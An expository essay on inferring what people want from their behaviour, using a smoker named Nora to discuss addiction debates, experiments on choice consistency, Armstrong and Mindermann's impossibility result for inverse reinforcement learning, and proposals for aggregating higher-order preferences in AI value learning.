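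Small limits on control can add up over time. Suppose Nora gives up smoking and has 20 cravings a day, with a 99% chance of resisting each one. If the cravings are independent, she has an 82% chance of getting through a day without smoking, a 24% chance of getting through a week, and about a 0.2% chance of getting through a month. Pointing a gun at her during one craving would show that she can resist it, but she resists nearly all of them anyway. Sripada makes this kind of argument about lapses of attention in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and he thinks his general account extends to addiction.

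He also argues that Caplan can't explain why people with conditions such as ADHD spend months in demanding treatment to change behaviour that, on Caplan's view, they already prefer. Social disapproval doesn't explain it either. If they prefer their behaviour even with the disapproval, they have no reason to seek treatment, and if they don't, they would simply behave differently.

Caplan could answer that these patients have a meta-preference for different preferences. Sripada thinks this answer leads to a dilemma. If a depressed woman's strongest preference is to stay in bed, why is she at the clinic trying to get rid of it? But if her wish to lose that preference is stronger, then staying in bed isn't what she most prefers, and some constraint must be stopping her from getting what she wants.

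This seems too quick to me, because the two preferences apply to different choices, often made at different times. Nora might go to a clinic on Tuesday morning, when she has no craving, and smoke on Saturday night, when she does. The models of temptation and discounting described earlier allow for this without any failure of control. She can't remove her craving by pressing a button, but that limits her ability to change her tastes, not her ability to refuse a cigarette. So her visits to the clinic wouldn't show that Sripada's model is right, but they would be good evidence that she wants to change, because people rarely go through months of expensive treatment to support an excuse.

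### Three years of meetings

Alexander made a similar point about alcoholics in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*. He describes a man who drinks for years, quits, and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After a terrible day, the man gets drunk and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. Doctors save him, and he goes back to his meetings. Alexander says that if this man is only pretending to regret his drinking, he has built "a pretty disproportionately big web of lies", especially as probably nobody would have blamed him for one night of drinking.

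Caplan invites this sort of comparison. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, he says his claim is that strange preferences usually fit the facts of strange behaviour better than illness does. The facts here should include the man's whole history. If we look only at the night he got drunk, the simplest explanation is that he likes drinking. But he also went to about 470 meetings, and to explain those as part of an excuse we would have to add several assumptions:

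- He stayed sober for three years although he would rather have been drinking.
- Throughout that time, somebody's good opinion was worth three evenings a week to him.
- No cheaper excuse would have satisfied that person.
- He staged the suicide attempt, or made it for some unrelated reason.

Even if we generously give each assumption a probability of one half, given the ones before it, all four are true with a probability of only 1 in 16. The alternative is that he likes drinking, wishes he didn't, and occasionally gives in. This adds two assumptions to his liking for drink, and at the same rate both are true with a probability of 1 in 4. It is the simpler explanation of the three years, though it looks more complicated if we consider only one night. Counting assumptions is a crude substitute for estimating likelihoods and can't settle every dispute between explanations that fit the same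 behaviour, but it shows why we shouldn't judge simplicity from a single episode.

The 470 meetings aren't independent pieces of evidence, and Nora's repeated complaints wouldn't be either, because in each case one decision to keep up appearances could have produced them all. But complaining takes little effort, while each meeting took up one of this man's evenings. How strongly the meetings suggest he was sincere depends on whether he could have gained enough from pretending to justify giving up all those evenings. If a court had ordered him to attend, the meetings would be very weak evidence.

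Caplan replies that his account is often illuminating even if it doesn't fully explain how alcoholics behave. He says people often wish they had different preferences, and can feel conflict and remorse without being sick, as Judas did when he betrayed Jesus, felt guilty and hanged himself. But if the AA member feels real remorse and wishes he didn't want to drink, his regret is not an excuse. Caplan and Alexander still disagree about whether the AA member is ill, but someone who only wants to know his preferences can leave that question open.

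Alexander also parodies the argument from excuses by suggesting that Caplan, a well-known libertarian, is secretly a Republican who has written hundreds of essays as cover to fit in among academics. Caplan answers that if society treated people like him harshly unless they called themselves libertarians, it *would* be reasonable to wonder whether he was sincere. This is a good answer, and it also applies to statements of regret. They deserve less weight when the speaker had a lot to gain by making them, and more when she had nothing to gain or had to give something up.

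### Nora's sister in the room

In the earlier calculation, nobody in particular was watching when Nora refused the carton. Suppose instead that her sister was standing next to her. A contented smoker who wants to hide her habit now has a reason to refuse, so we can raise the probability that she refuses from .1 to .4. She will probably keep up the story after refusing in front of her sister, so the probability that she says she wishes she didn't want to smoke rises from .4 to .9. The other likelihoods stay the same.

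| Explanation | Sister absent | Sister watching | Then accepts the pill in secret | Then refuses the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker who lies | 6% | 38% | 10% | 55% |
| Unwilling smoker | 45% | 29% | 63% | 9% |
| Smokes only in company | 19% | 13% | 7% | 16% |
| Cares what companions want, not about smoking | 20% | 13% | 11% | 14% |
| No settled preference | 10% | 6% | 9% | 5% |

With her sister watching, lying becomes the most probable explanation, at 38% against 29% for the unwilling smoker. It leads only because the observer gave it a higher prior. The three observations together still slightly favour the unwilling smoker, since their probability is .432 if Nora is an unwilling smoker and .324 if she is a contented liar. With equal priors for all five explanations, the unwilling smoker would lead the liar by 30% to 22%.

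If Nora smokes only to please her companions, her sister's presence might also affect her, since her sister is now one of them. Even if we raise the probabilities of Nora's refusal and remark on that assumption to .9 each, lying is still the most likely explanation, at 35% to 27%.

A motive to lie doesn't show that someone is lying. Alexander says he firmly believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere but would deny it if threatened with electric shock treatment. Pressure can produce the same answer from people who believe it and people who don't. When Nora's sister is listening, contented and unwilling smokers are equally likely to express regret, so we can't tell from Nora's regret which kind she is.

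It would be better to offer Nora the secret pill than to question her more closely in front of her sister, which wouldn't solve this. The pill would take away a pleasure that a contented smoker wants to keep. If Nora accepts it, the probability that she is an unwilling smoker returns to 63% and the probability that she is lying falls to 10%. If she refuses, the probability that she is lying rises to 55%.

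### Believing one's own excuse

People can also mislead others without lying, by first misleading themselves. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Wanting To Want*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that this is usually why people wish they had different preferences. He thinks our actual preferences serve our practical interests, while the ones we wish we had would impress other people.

Hanson's example is attraction. Most people can easily tell how good-looking somebody is, but intelligence is harder to judge. People who judge it well are probably intelligent themselves and have a reason to give it more weight, much as a person with good colour vision pays more attention to colour when picking fruit. Caring a lot about other people's intelligence therefore makes a good impression. He thinks evolution may have shaped us to exaggerate how much we care, and to believe the exaggeration because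 that helps us convince others.

Hanson offers no data for this, and some cases fit it awkwardly. The workaholic who wishes she cared less about work, for example, may live among people who admire her for caring so much. Still, his account could explain why people so often wish for preferences that others would approve of. The wishes could still be sincere. Nora might want to lose her craving only because evolution made her care how she looks to others, and still be delighted to lose it. In Hanson's account, people misjudge their *first-order* preferences, because they mistake what they want to want for what they already want. A smoker who made this mistake would tell her sister that she doesn't much like cigarettes.

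A person might also be wrong about her second-order preferences. She could sincerely believe that she wants to be rid of her craving, yet find a reason to put off taking a pill that would remove it whenever somebody offers her one. A liar wouldn't take the pill either, so we can't tell from this behavior whether she is lying or mistaken.

A private bet might distinguish a liar from a self-deceived smoker. Before offering the pill, the observer could ask Nora to bet a small sum on whether she would take it. A liar knows she wouldn't and bets against it, while a self-deceived smoker bets that she would and loses. The sum has to be small, or winning the bet becomes a reason to take the pill. The observer could still mistake a naive unwilling smoker for a liar, because she might expect to quit without the pill and correctly bet that she would refuse it.

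### When people correct themselves

People sometimes contradict themselves only because they haven't noticed the contradiction. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this by showing people their inconsistencies and letting them decide what to change.

The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first saw six rules of rational choice, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for lotteries. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Another was essentially property α, the condition that Erna and the dinner guest violated. For each rule, participants could let the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. The answers express higher-order preferences because the answers are about how to decide.

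About 85% of participants chose to follow each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as a rule that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Only about 10% chose these opposite rules, so participants weren't just agreeing to every rule they saw.

Participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when answering them. Participants who had chosen a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't chosen it broke it 24% of the time. This difference could easily be due to chance, so wanting to follow a rule apparently didn't help people follow it.

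Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their answers about lotteries. They could drop the rule, change their answers, do both, or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using the independence rule, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not reverse a person's preference between them. The table shows how people responded.

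| Conflicts with | Left both unchanged | Dropped the rule | Changed answers to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six rules (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites (124 conflicts) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471 conflicts) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online (216 conflicts) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people whose answers conflicted with one of the six rules usually resolved the conflict, if they did so at all, by keeping the rule and changing their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this to mean the original answers were mistakes by the participants' own standards. That seems reasonable, especially since people were much less willing to change their answers to fit the opposite rules.

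The online results are less encouraging, because people changed their answers to fit independence and its opposite equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier choices online, but some participants may have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen. Participants who scored below average on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their answers to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), whereas those who scored above average did both about equally often. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that such experiments involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". If so, a revised choice may partly reflect what the participant has just been taught.

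The 37% of conflicts that people left unresolved are also hard to interpret, because some participants may have just been tired. In a version where making their own choice cost them $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

We could try something similar with Nora by pointing out that she accepted a cigarette and then said she wished she didn't want to smoke. She might call the cigarette a slip or take back the remark. If she stands by both, she could be an unwilling smoker, whose preferences don't contradict each other and so need no correction, or she could be tired of our questions. Unlike the people choosing lotteries, she has a craving, so at breakfast she may sincerely call the cigarette a mistake and then accept another that evening.

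### How anyone can lie about what they value

Stuart Armstrong, who came up with the example of the man choosing apples and oranges, raises a more basic puzzle in *Using lying to detect human values*. People claim values they plainly don't have, and sometimes their grimaces and hesitations give them away. But Armstrong argues that we can't work out an irrational agent's values from its behaviour without further assumptions. If nobody can check what a person values, even in principle, how can she lie about it, and why would she show signs of lying?

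Armstrong proposes that people have a model of their own values, and that we use this model to define what those values are. We evolved to use the same model to interpret other people, and because it is similar across people, we mostly agree about what others want. A person's own values therefore feel like facts to her, and lying about them produces the same reactions as lying about where she was last night.

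To help AI systems learn human values, Armstrong proposes training a system to detect lies about facts, where we can check the answers, and then giving it a large collection of statements about values and preferences. The system could then identify which of these statements people meant. He acknowledges that this depends on the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

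If the method worked, it could expose Nora as a contented smoker who pretends to have regrets, or as someone who has no craving but tells her sister what she wants to hear. It would work better on some statements than on others, though. As one reader comments on the post, "I value animals" is much less informative than "I value animals more than economic growth". Similarly, even if Nora is honest when she says "I wish I didn't want to smoke", we don't learn what she would give up to lose that desire.

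Another reader makes a more serious objection. In most of the cases he has observed, people who claimed values they obviously lacked, such as kindness or a love of animals, sincerely believed they had them and unconsciously ignored everything they did that suggested otherwise. If Hanson is right, we should expect this, because people who believe their own exaggerations are more convincing. A contented smoker who sincerely believes that she longs to quit would pass a lie detector test, and the observer would then be more confident that she is an unwilling smoker.

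## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Suppose an observer knew what Nora would do in every possible situation, including whether she would take the cigarette, the carton and the secret pill, with or without her sister in the room, and what she would say about each. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the observer still could not work out what she wants. Armstrong's puzzle about how people can lie about their values starts from this argument.

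### One policy, many explanations

Call the complete list of what Nora would do her *policy*, π, so that π(s) is her action in situation s. Mindermann and Armstrong explain a policy by two things. The reward function R scores each action in each situation, from −1 to 1, by how much she wants it. The *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It is a complete choice model, which contains all her skill, false beliefs and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain Nora if

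p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Any R is compatible with π, because some planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. Nora's behaviour is therefore compatible with a reward function that values only collecting stamps.

We can build three such explanations from her policy π. Let M be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever Nora does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Let G be the greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and let K be the planner that returns π for every reward function. We define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so −G always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

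| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Nora | Reward for accepting the cigarette | Reward for declining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | M | She is fully rational and wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 |
| K | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and acts by reflex | 0 | 0 |
| −G | −M | She hates what she does and always picks the worst action | −1 | 0 |

In all three cases she accepts the cigarette at the party, and the three explanations agree about everything else she would ever do.

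Sensible explanations also have negatives that fit the same behaviour. If p and R fit Nora's policy, so do −p and −R, because (−p)(−R) = p(R). Suppose she wants to be free of cigarettes and occasionally slips. Her behaviour fits equally well with wanting to be addicted and nearly always failing.

An AI system that picked the wrong explanation could do a lot of damage. The *regret* of its policy is how much less reward it gets than the most it could have got. Mindermann and Armstrong use a "no free lunch" result from Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a shopping system must either buy Nora cigarettes or not, and the right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. If it always buys them, its regret could be 10. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 5 whichever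 choice is right, and no policy can guarantee less.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. If we double every reward or add a constant, Nora's ranking of her options stays the same. Other ambiguity disappears if we watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But when we don't know how rational the person is, watching them more may not help. Mindermann and Armstrong see this as an instance of David Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

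### Why the simplest explanation isn't the sensible one

The explanations in the table look contrived, so preferring simpler ones might rule them out. Simplicity seemed to help with the drinker who went to meetings for three years, but in that case we had already assumed a lot about why people go to meetings.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy and takes only a little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. M and K are easy to write once we have the policy, and G only searches for the highest number. The three contrived explanations are therefore hardly longer than the policy, which makes them about as short as an explanation can be.

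A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify which of Nora's actions are mistakes and how large they are. Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with *anchoring*, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

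As an invented example, Nora's policy might take 10,000 lines of code, the greedy explanation 10,010, a sensible explanation 10,500 and its negative 10,502. If we preferred shorter programs, we would choose the greedy explanation. Even if we could exclude all the contrived explanations, length would barely distinguish the sensible explanation from its negative.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but have not proved, that sensible explanations are longer. They support this with evidence that judgments of rationality depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the rational answer to some problems about gambles, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect what people say about their own values. If judgments of rationality do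 depend on the judge, a sensible explanation of Nora contains information about the person explaining her as well as about Nora.

The result also depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation, but they would already have to know that explanation, so this does little to help find it.

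Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers counting a program's running time as well as its length, but K with zero reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows G, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Nora acts purely on reflex in some situations and perfectly rationally in the rest.

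### Which one is the bias?

People could realistically disagree about whether Nora's craving or her wish to be rid of it reflects what she really wants. We can call either one the reward and the other the bias.

| What Nora does | If the wish is the reward and the craving is a bias | If the craving is the reward and guilt is a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a cigarette | The craving overcomes her | She gets what she wants |
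| Refuses the carton | She gets what she wants | Guilt overcomes her |
| Complains to her sister | She reports what she wants | Guilt distorts what she says |
| Takes the secret pill | She gets what she wants | Guilt makes her give up a pleasure she values |

Both explanations can predict everything Nora does, including taking the pill. Earlier, we treated her taking the pill as strong evidence that she is an unwilling smoker, partly because we assumed that a contented smoker would rarely take it. Someone who thinks guilt often makes people act against their own interests could reject that assumption, and nothing Nora does will prove him wrong.

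If Nora takes the pill, we still learn that she is disposed to end her craving even when nobody is watching, which helps us predict what she will do next. But we don't know whether to treat this disposition as a preference or an error. A friend who thinks the craving is the error would hide her cigarettes, while one who thinks the guilt is the error would tell her to stop worrying and enjoy them. Or neither may be an error, and her reward function may include both the pleasure of smoking and the value of not craving it.

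The same problem arises if somebody else caused the craving. Suppose Nora started smoking because of an advertising campaign. She may now rationally want cigarettes, or her preferences may be unchanged and the advertisements may be overriding them. Mindermann and Armstrong define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. But we can't calculate her regret without first deciding what her reward function is.

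### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong gives a more everyday example, devised by Xavier O'Rourke, in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*. Alice is playing the last round of a poker game against Bob. In one version, she has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She can call and compare hands, or fold and lose what she has already bet.

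Alice might want to win money, or she might want Bob and hope that winning big will put him in a good mood. In this hand, the two motives rank the outcomes in opposite order.

| | She thinks Bob has the worse hand | She thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| She wants to lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

When Alice calls, she may expect to win based on the odds and want to win, or expect to lose based on Bob's confidence and want to lose. Her call rules out the other two combinations of belief and motive, but we can't tell from it which of these two is correct.

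Her behaviour in earlier rounds may not help. Even if she wants Bob, she might have played to win before so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help either, since people often lie about attraction and poker strategy.

Armstrong agrees in a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, that in practice we could probably find out what Alice wants by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. But he thinks we can interpret this behaviour only because we already assume a great deal about how people work. A creature that wasn't human as we understand humans could want Bob and yet behave in every situation exactly like someone who wanted money.

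We might do better by looking at how Alice reaches her decision. Suppose she is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. Both call in this hand, but the first seems to be trying to win and the second to lose. Mindermann and Armstrong's result doesn't rule out telling them apart this way, because it applies only to an observer who sees what a person does and not how she decides.

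However, we need to know what the parts of the program mean. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers a part that produces a higher number when Bob looks confident. A higher number could mean that Alice thinks Bob has a stronger hand, or a weaker one if she thinks he is a good bluffer. If we chose the wrong meaning, we would get her motive backwards. We could be more certain of the meaning if the number changed in the direction we expected after Bob revealed his cards.

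Similarly, suppose a brain scan found a process that became active whenever Nora refused cigarettes. It could reflect concern for her lungs or fear of her sister. We could check whether it responded more to an article about cancer or to her sister entering the room. Armstrong admits that using neuroscience to identify people's values is mostly science fiction. Even with a perfect scan, we would still have to assume that certain processes in her brain count as her preferences.

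### Learning the biases from data

A more practical approach is to learn people's biases by watching them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people whose reward functions they knew. Each moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Of the 12 kinds of simulated people, one planned perfectly and five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive about temptation, or sophisticated about it. The other six planned in the same ways but also made random errors.

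Shah and colleagues used a neural network to learn the planner from 8,000 examples. They assumed that each simulated person planned the same way on every grid, and added one of two further assumptions. One was that the observer knew the person's rewards on some grids, so the network could learn the planner there and use it to infer the rewards on the others. The other was that the person was close to optimal, so the network started as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to fit the behaviour.

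They measured success by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and calculating how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table shows averages over all 12 kinds of people.

| Assumption | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| The person follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| The person is close to optimal, and the network learns the rest | 86.4% |
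| The observer knows the rewards on some grids | 89.5% |
| Only that the person plans the same way on every grid | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with an extra assumption. Without one, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. Yet this version predicted behaviour best, getting 72% of a perfect planner's moves right on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. A model can therefore predict a person's behaviour well and still be no use for inferring what she wants.

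Shah and colleagues were not very optimistic about their method, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. But learning did much better in some other cases. With naive people who also made random errors, the network that knew some of the rewards earned 98.5%, while the exact planner, which made no allowance for those errors, earned 48%.

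Either assumption would be hard to apply to Nora. If she smokes at most parties and we assume she is close to optimal, we will tend to infer that she wants to smoke. In an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah says the softmax rule has this problem too.

The other approach requires situations in which we already know what Nora wants. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does. We could learn how Nora plans when she is trying to win tickets. But we would then have to assume that she plans the same way around cigarettes, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Her planning is especially likely to differ when she has a craving.

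In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. They report nearly perfect results on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The method doesn't require a theory of people's mistakes, as long as the people it is later used on behave like those in the training data. But the rewards of the people in that data must already be known. To use the method on Nora, somebody would have to label thousands of smokers as wanting to smoke or wanting to quit, and those labels would already contain the judgment we were hoping to learn.

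### How wrong can the choice model be?

No choice model is exactly right, but misjudging how random someone's choices are seems fairly harmless. Because only the product of β and utility affects choices, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a person who is more or less random than expected as one whose rewards are on a different scale. It derives a limit on how far her behaviour can fall short of what the model predicts. This limit grows with the square of the error, so it is 1/25 as large for a 10% error as for a 50% error.

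Misjudging the *kind* of mistakes people make can be much worse. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a 2023 result that, when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, arbitrarily small errors in the choice model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. They also note that assuming softmax eventually identifies the best action only if the person takes it more often than any other. Someone who usually gives in to a craving she would be better off resisting doesn't meet this condition. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which more accurate choice models led to more accurate inferred rewards.

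A choice model can be wrong even when it fits the data well. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a false assumption can fit behaviour perfectly, yet give the wrong rewards and wrongly predict what the person would do if circumstances changed.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove something similar about people who misperceive the results of their choices. Suppose Nora tries to resist her craving by chewing gum, which works 80% of the time, or by going for a walk, which works 40%. If she fails to notice half of her successes, gum and walks will seem to her to work 40% and 20% of the time. She will then behave exactly like someone who notices every success but for whom gum and walks really work only 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only their behaviour can only guess which person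 is which.

Intervening can reveal some biases. Suppose Nora has *confirmation bias* and discounts any failure of a method she already trusts. If we secretly made the gum fail many times in a row, an unbiased person would give up on it, while Nora would keep chewing. This wouldn't expose someone who overlooks only successes, because that person notices failures as well as anyone does. Biechy and colleagues also assume that the user wants the methods to succeed and chooses between them by a known rule. Their test can detect a distorted view of what works, but not whether Nora's craving or her wish to lose it is the bias.

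### Borrowing the assumptions people already make

Since we need normative assumptions, Armstrong proposes using the ones that people already make about each other. For example, we mostly agree about when somebody is angry, and most of us think that being drunk makes people less rational. He thinks learning people's values is therefore "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". An AI system would need to learn how people interpret one another, and could then interpret any individual in the same way.

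One reader of his post objects that these interpretations are no easier to identify than preferences. To learn what Nora's sister thinks Nora wants, we would have to interpret the sister's behaviour, and she may be biased too. Armstrong agrees that identifying interpretations is no easier, but he doesn't think either problem is insoluble.

Armstrong then suggests a definition that doesn't depend on behaviour. People imagine situations and label some of the possible actions or outcomes as better or worse. He treats each imagined situation, with its labels, as a basic component of a person's preferences. The definition covers higher-order preferences, since a person can imagine having different desires. So Nora's thoughts "a cigarette would be lovely" and "I'd be better off without this craving" would both count as evidence of what she wants.

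The definition doesn't settle every case. Armstrong doesn't count reflexes as values, but he does count people's attitudes towards their own reflexes. If Nora's craving is a reflex, only her wish to lose it counts, whereas if the craving involves imagining how good a cigarette would be, both count. The reader also points out that we imagine other people's judgments. When Nora imagines her sister's disapproval, she mentally labels smoking as bad, but the label belongs to her model of her sister. An observer who mistook it for Nora's own would attribute to her a second-order preference she doesn't have.

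People's shared assumptions may also be least reliable when someone is in conflict with herself. *Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) found that participants were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Participants with different values therefore disagreed about the true self. For instance, liberals and conservatives tended to reach different conclusions about a man who was attracted to other men but believed that this was wrong. Participants tended to identify the true self with whichever side matched their own values, whether that was the belief or the feeling.

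These studies were about moral conflicts, and people may judge a craving for cigarettes differently. But if the same tendency applies, someone who disapproves of smoking will think Nora revealed her true self when she complained to her sister, while someone who thinks people worry too much about their health may think she revealed it at the party.

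## Deciding which preference to act on

Nora's behaviour could not settle whether she smokes from desire or reflex, or whether she sincerely wishes she didn't want to smoke or is putting on a show for her sister. Suppose we now know that both the desire and the wish are real. Whoever does her shopping still has to decide whether to buy cigarettes. The shopper could side with her higher-order preference, weigh the two preferences against each other, or go by what she chooses, on the grounds that her choice is what she wants.

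### Letting the higher order win

Armstrong tries the simplest version of this rule in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a proposal for AI systems that learn from human behaviour. The system starts with the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, then corrects them for bias. Her higher-order preferences alone determine the correction, so something counts as a bias only if she disowns it at some level. She might disown an influence on her decisions, such as prejudice or worry, or she might want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency from one day to the next.

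Under this normative assumption, Nora, not an observer, judges whether her craving or her guilt is the bias. If she disowns the craving, the system stops buying her cigarettes. It would still buy them for a contented smoker with the same habits, however much its designers disapproved.

A third-order preference can override a second-order one. Most people who hear about Morgenbesser switching pies would want their own choices not to depend on options they turn down. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake violates that principle, since she would take a different slice if the largest one disappeared. Armstrong says she has a third-order preference for keeping her manners over obeying the principle, and this restores her first-order preference for the second-largest slice. Similarly, someone who wants to procrastinate less might not want to lose her imagination by doing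 so. Her third-order preference for imagination would then override part of her second-order preference.

Giving higher-order preferences strict precedence ignores how strong each preference is. Suppose Nora reads a magazine article and mildly wishes she would stop fretting about her craving. This third-order preference opposes her second-order one, so the system starts buying cigarettes again. If she later decides that the mild wish was just laziness, the system stops buying them. Even a weak preference can reverse the decision if it is at a higher level. Armstrong stops at the fourth order because an endless series might never converge, but that still allows several reversals.

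Armstrong adopted strict precedence only because he didn't see how to weigh one level of preference against another, and he has since given it up. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, says that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. He has also argued that a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not override love for a particular person.

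A system that follows this rule also needs to know Nora's higher-order preferences, and it can influence them through the questions it asks. If it asked about her lungs every morning, she might disown a craving she would otherwise have tolerated. Armstrong suggests using only data the system cannot affect, such as her behaviour over the past year. But people rarely state higher-order preferences unprompted. If the system fills the gaps by working out how she would have answered questions, the result again depends on which questions it chooses.

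### Adding up the weights

In the later *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong tries to take the strength of values into account. He wants an adequate result rather than an elegant one. The result should not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value should have a strong influence unless her other values strongly oppose it.

The system considers statements that she might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon". Each statement v has a weight w(v), from 0 to 100, for how much she accepts it. It also has an endorsement θ(v, R), from −1 to 1, for how far it approves or disapproves of each possible reward R. In the simplest version,

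total reward = Σ_R [Σ_v w(v) × θ(v, R)] × R

In Armstrong's example, someone likes bacon but also wants to keep slim. The bacon reward is 1 if she always indulges and 0 if she never does, and the slimness reward is the reverse. Suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 60, "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 40, and each preference fully endorses its own reward. The table compares three diets using invented numbers.

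| Diet | Bacon reward | Slimness reward | Total with weights 60 and 40 | Total with weights 60 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bacon | 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Bacon at weekends | 0.7 | 0.8 | 74 | 50 |
| Never bacon | 0 | 1 | 40 | 10 |

With weights of 60 and 40, the compromise is the best choice. Suppose she also accepts, with a weight of 30, the statement "I'm not worried about my weight" (last column). This statement gives the slimness reward an endorsement of −1, so it reduces the weight on slimness from 40 to 10. She should then eat bacon whenever she likes.

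If the weight of that statement were 70, the simple sum would give slimness a weight of −30, and the system would try to make her fat. Offered a way for her to eat all the bacon she wanted and stay slim, it would score this at 60 − 30 = 30 and prefer ordinary bacon with the weight gain, at 60. But not caring about one's weight is different from wanting to be fat. Armstrong therefore lets disowning reduce a weight to zero but not below, which amounts to

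total reward = Σ_R max[0, Σ_v w(v) × θ(v, R)] × R

Both options then score 60, so the system has no reason to make her fatter. Someone who really wanted to be fat could still endorse the opposite reward, which the formula counts separately.

Nora disowns a reward in the same way when she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Suppose her desire to smoke has a weight of 50 and her concern for her lungs has a weight of 25. The next table shows whether the shopper should buy cigarettes under each rule, assuming that Nora smokes whenever she has them.

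| Weight of her wish | Weight left for smoking | Weighted sum | Higher order wins | Choice stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | Buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| 30 | 20 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| 70 | 0 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |

Only the weighted sum responds to how strongly she wishes she didn't want to smoke. Even when that wish has a weight of 70, the system rules out cigarettes only because of her concern for her lungs, and would be indifferent to her smoking if they were harmless. This seems right, because wishing you didn't want something doesn't mean you think having it is bad.

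A person can also hold two values that each count against the other. Nora might think "I should be rid of this craving", with a weight of 30, and also "smoking is a pleasure and I should stop feeling guilty about it", with a weight of 50. Armstrong's method puts the values in order, adjusts each one only by those before it, and averages the results over every possible order. If the pleasure comes first, it stays at 50 and the wish to be rid of the craving falls to 0. If the wish comes first, it stays at 30 and the pleasure falls to 20. The averages are 35 for the pleasure and 15 for the wish. Armstrong says this procedure has no real insight behind it and that he chose it because it always gives an answer.

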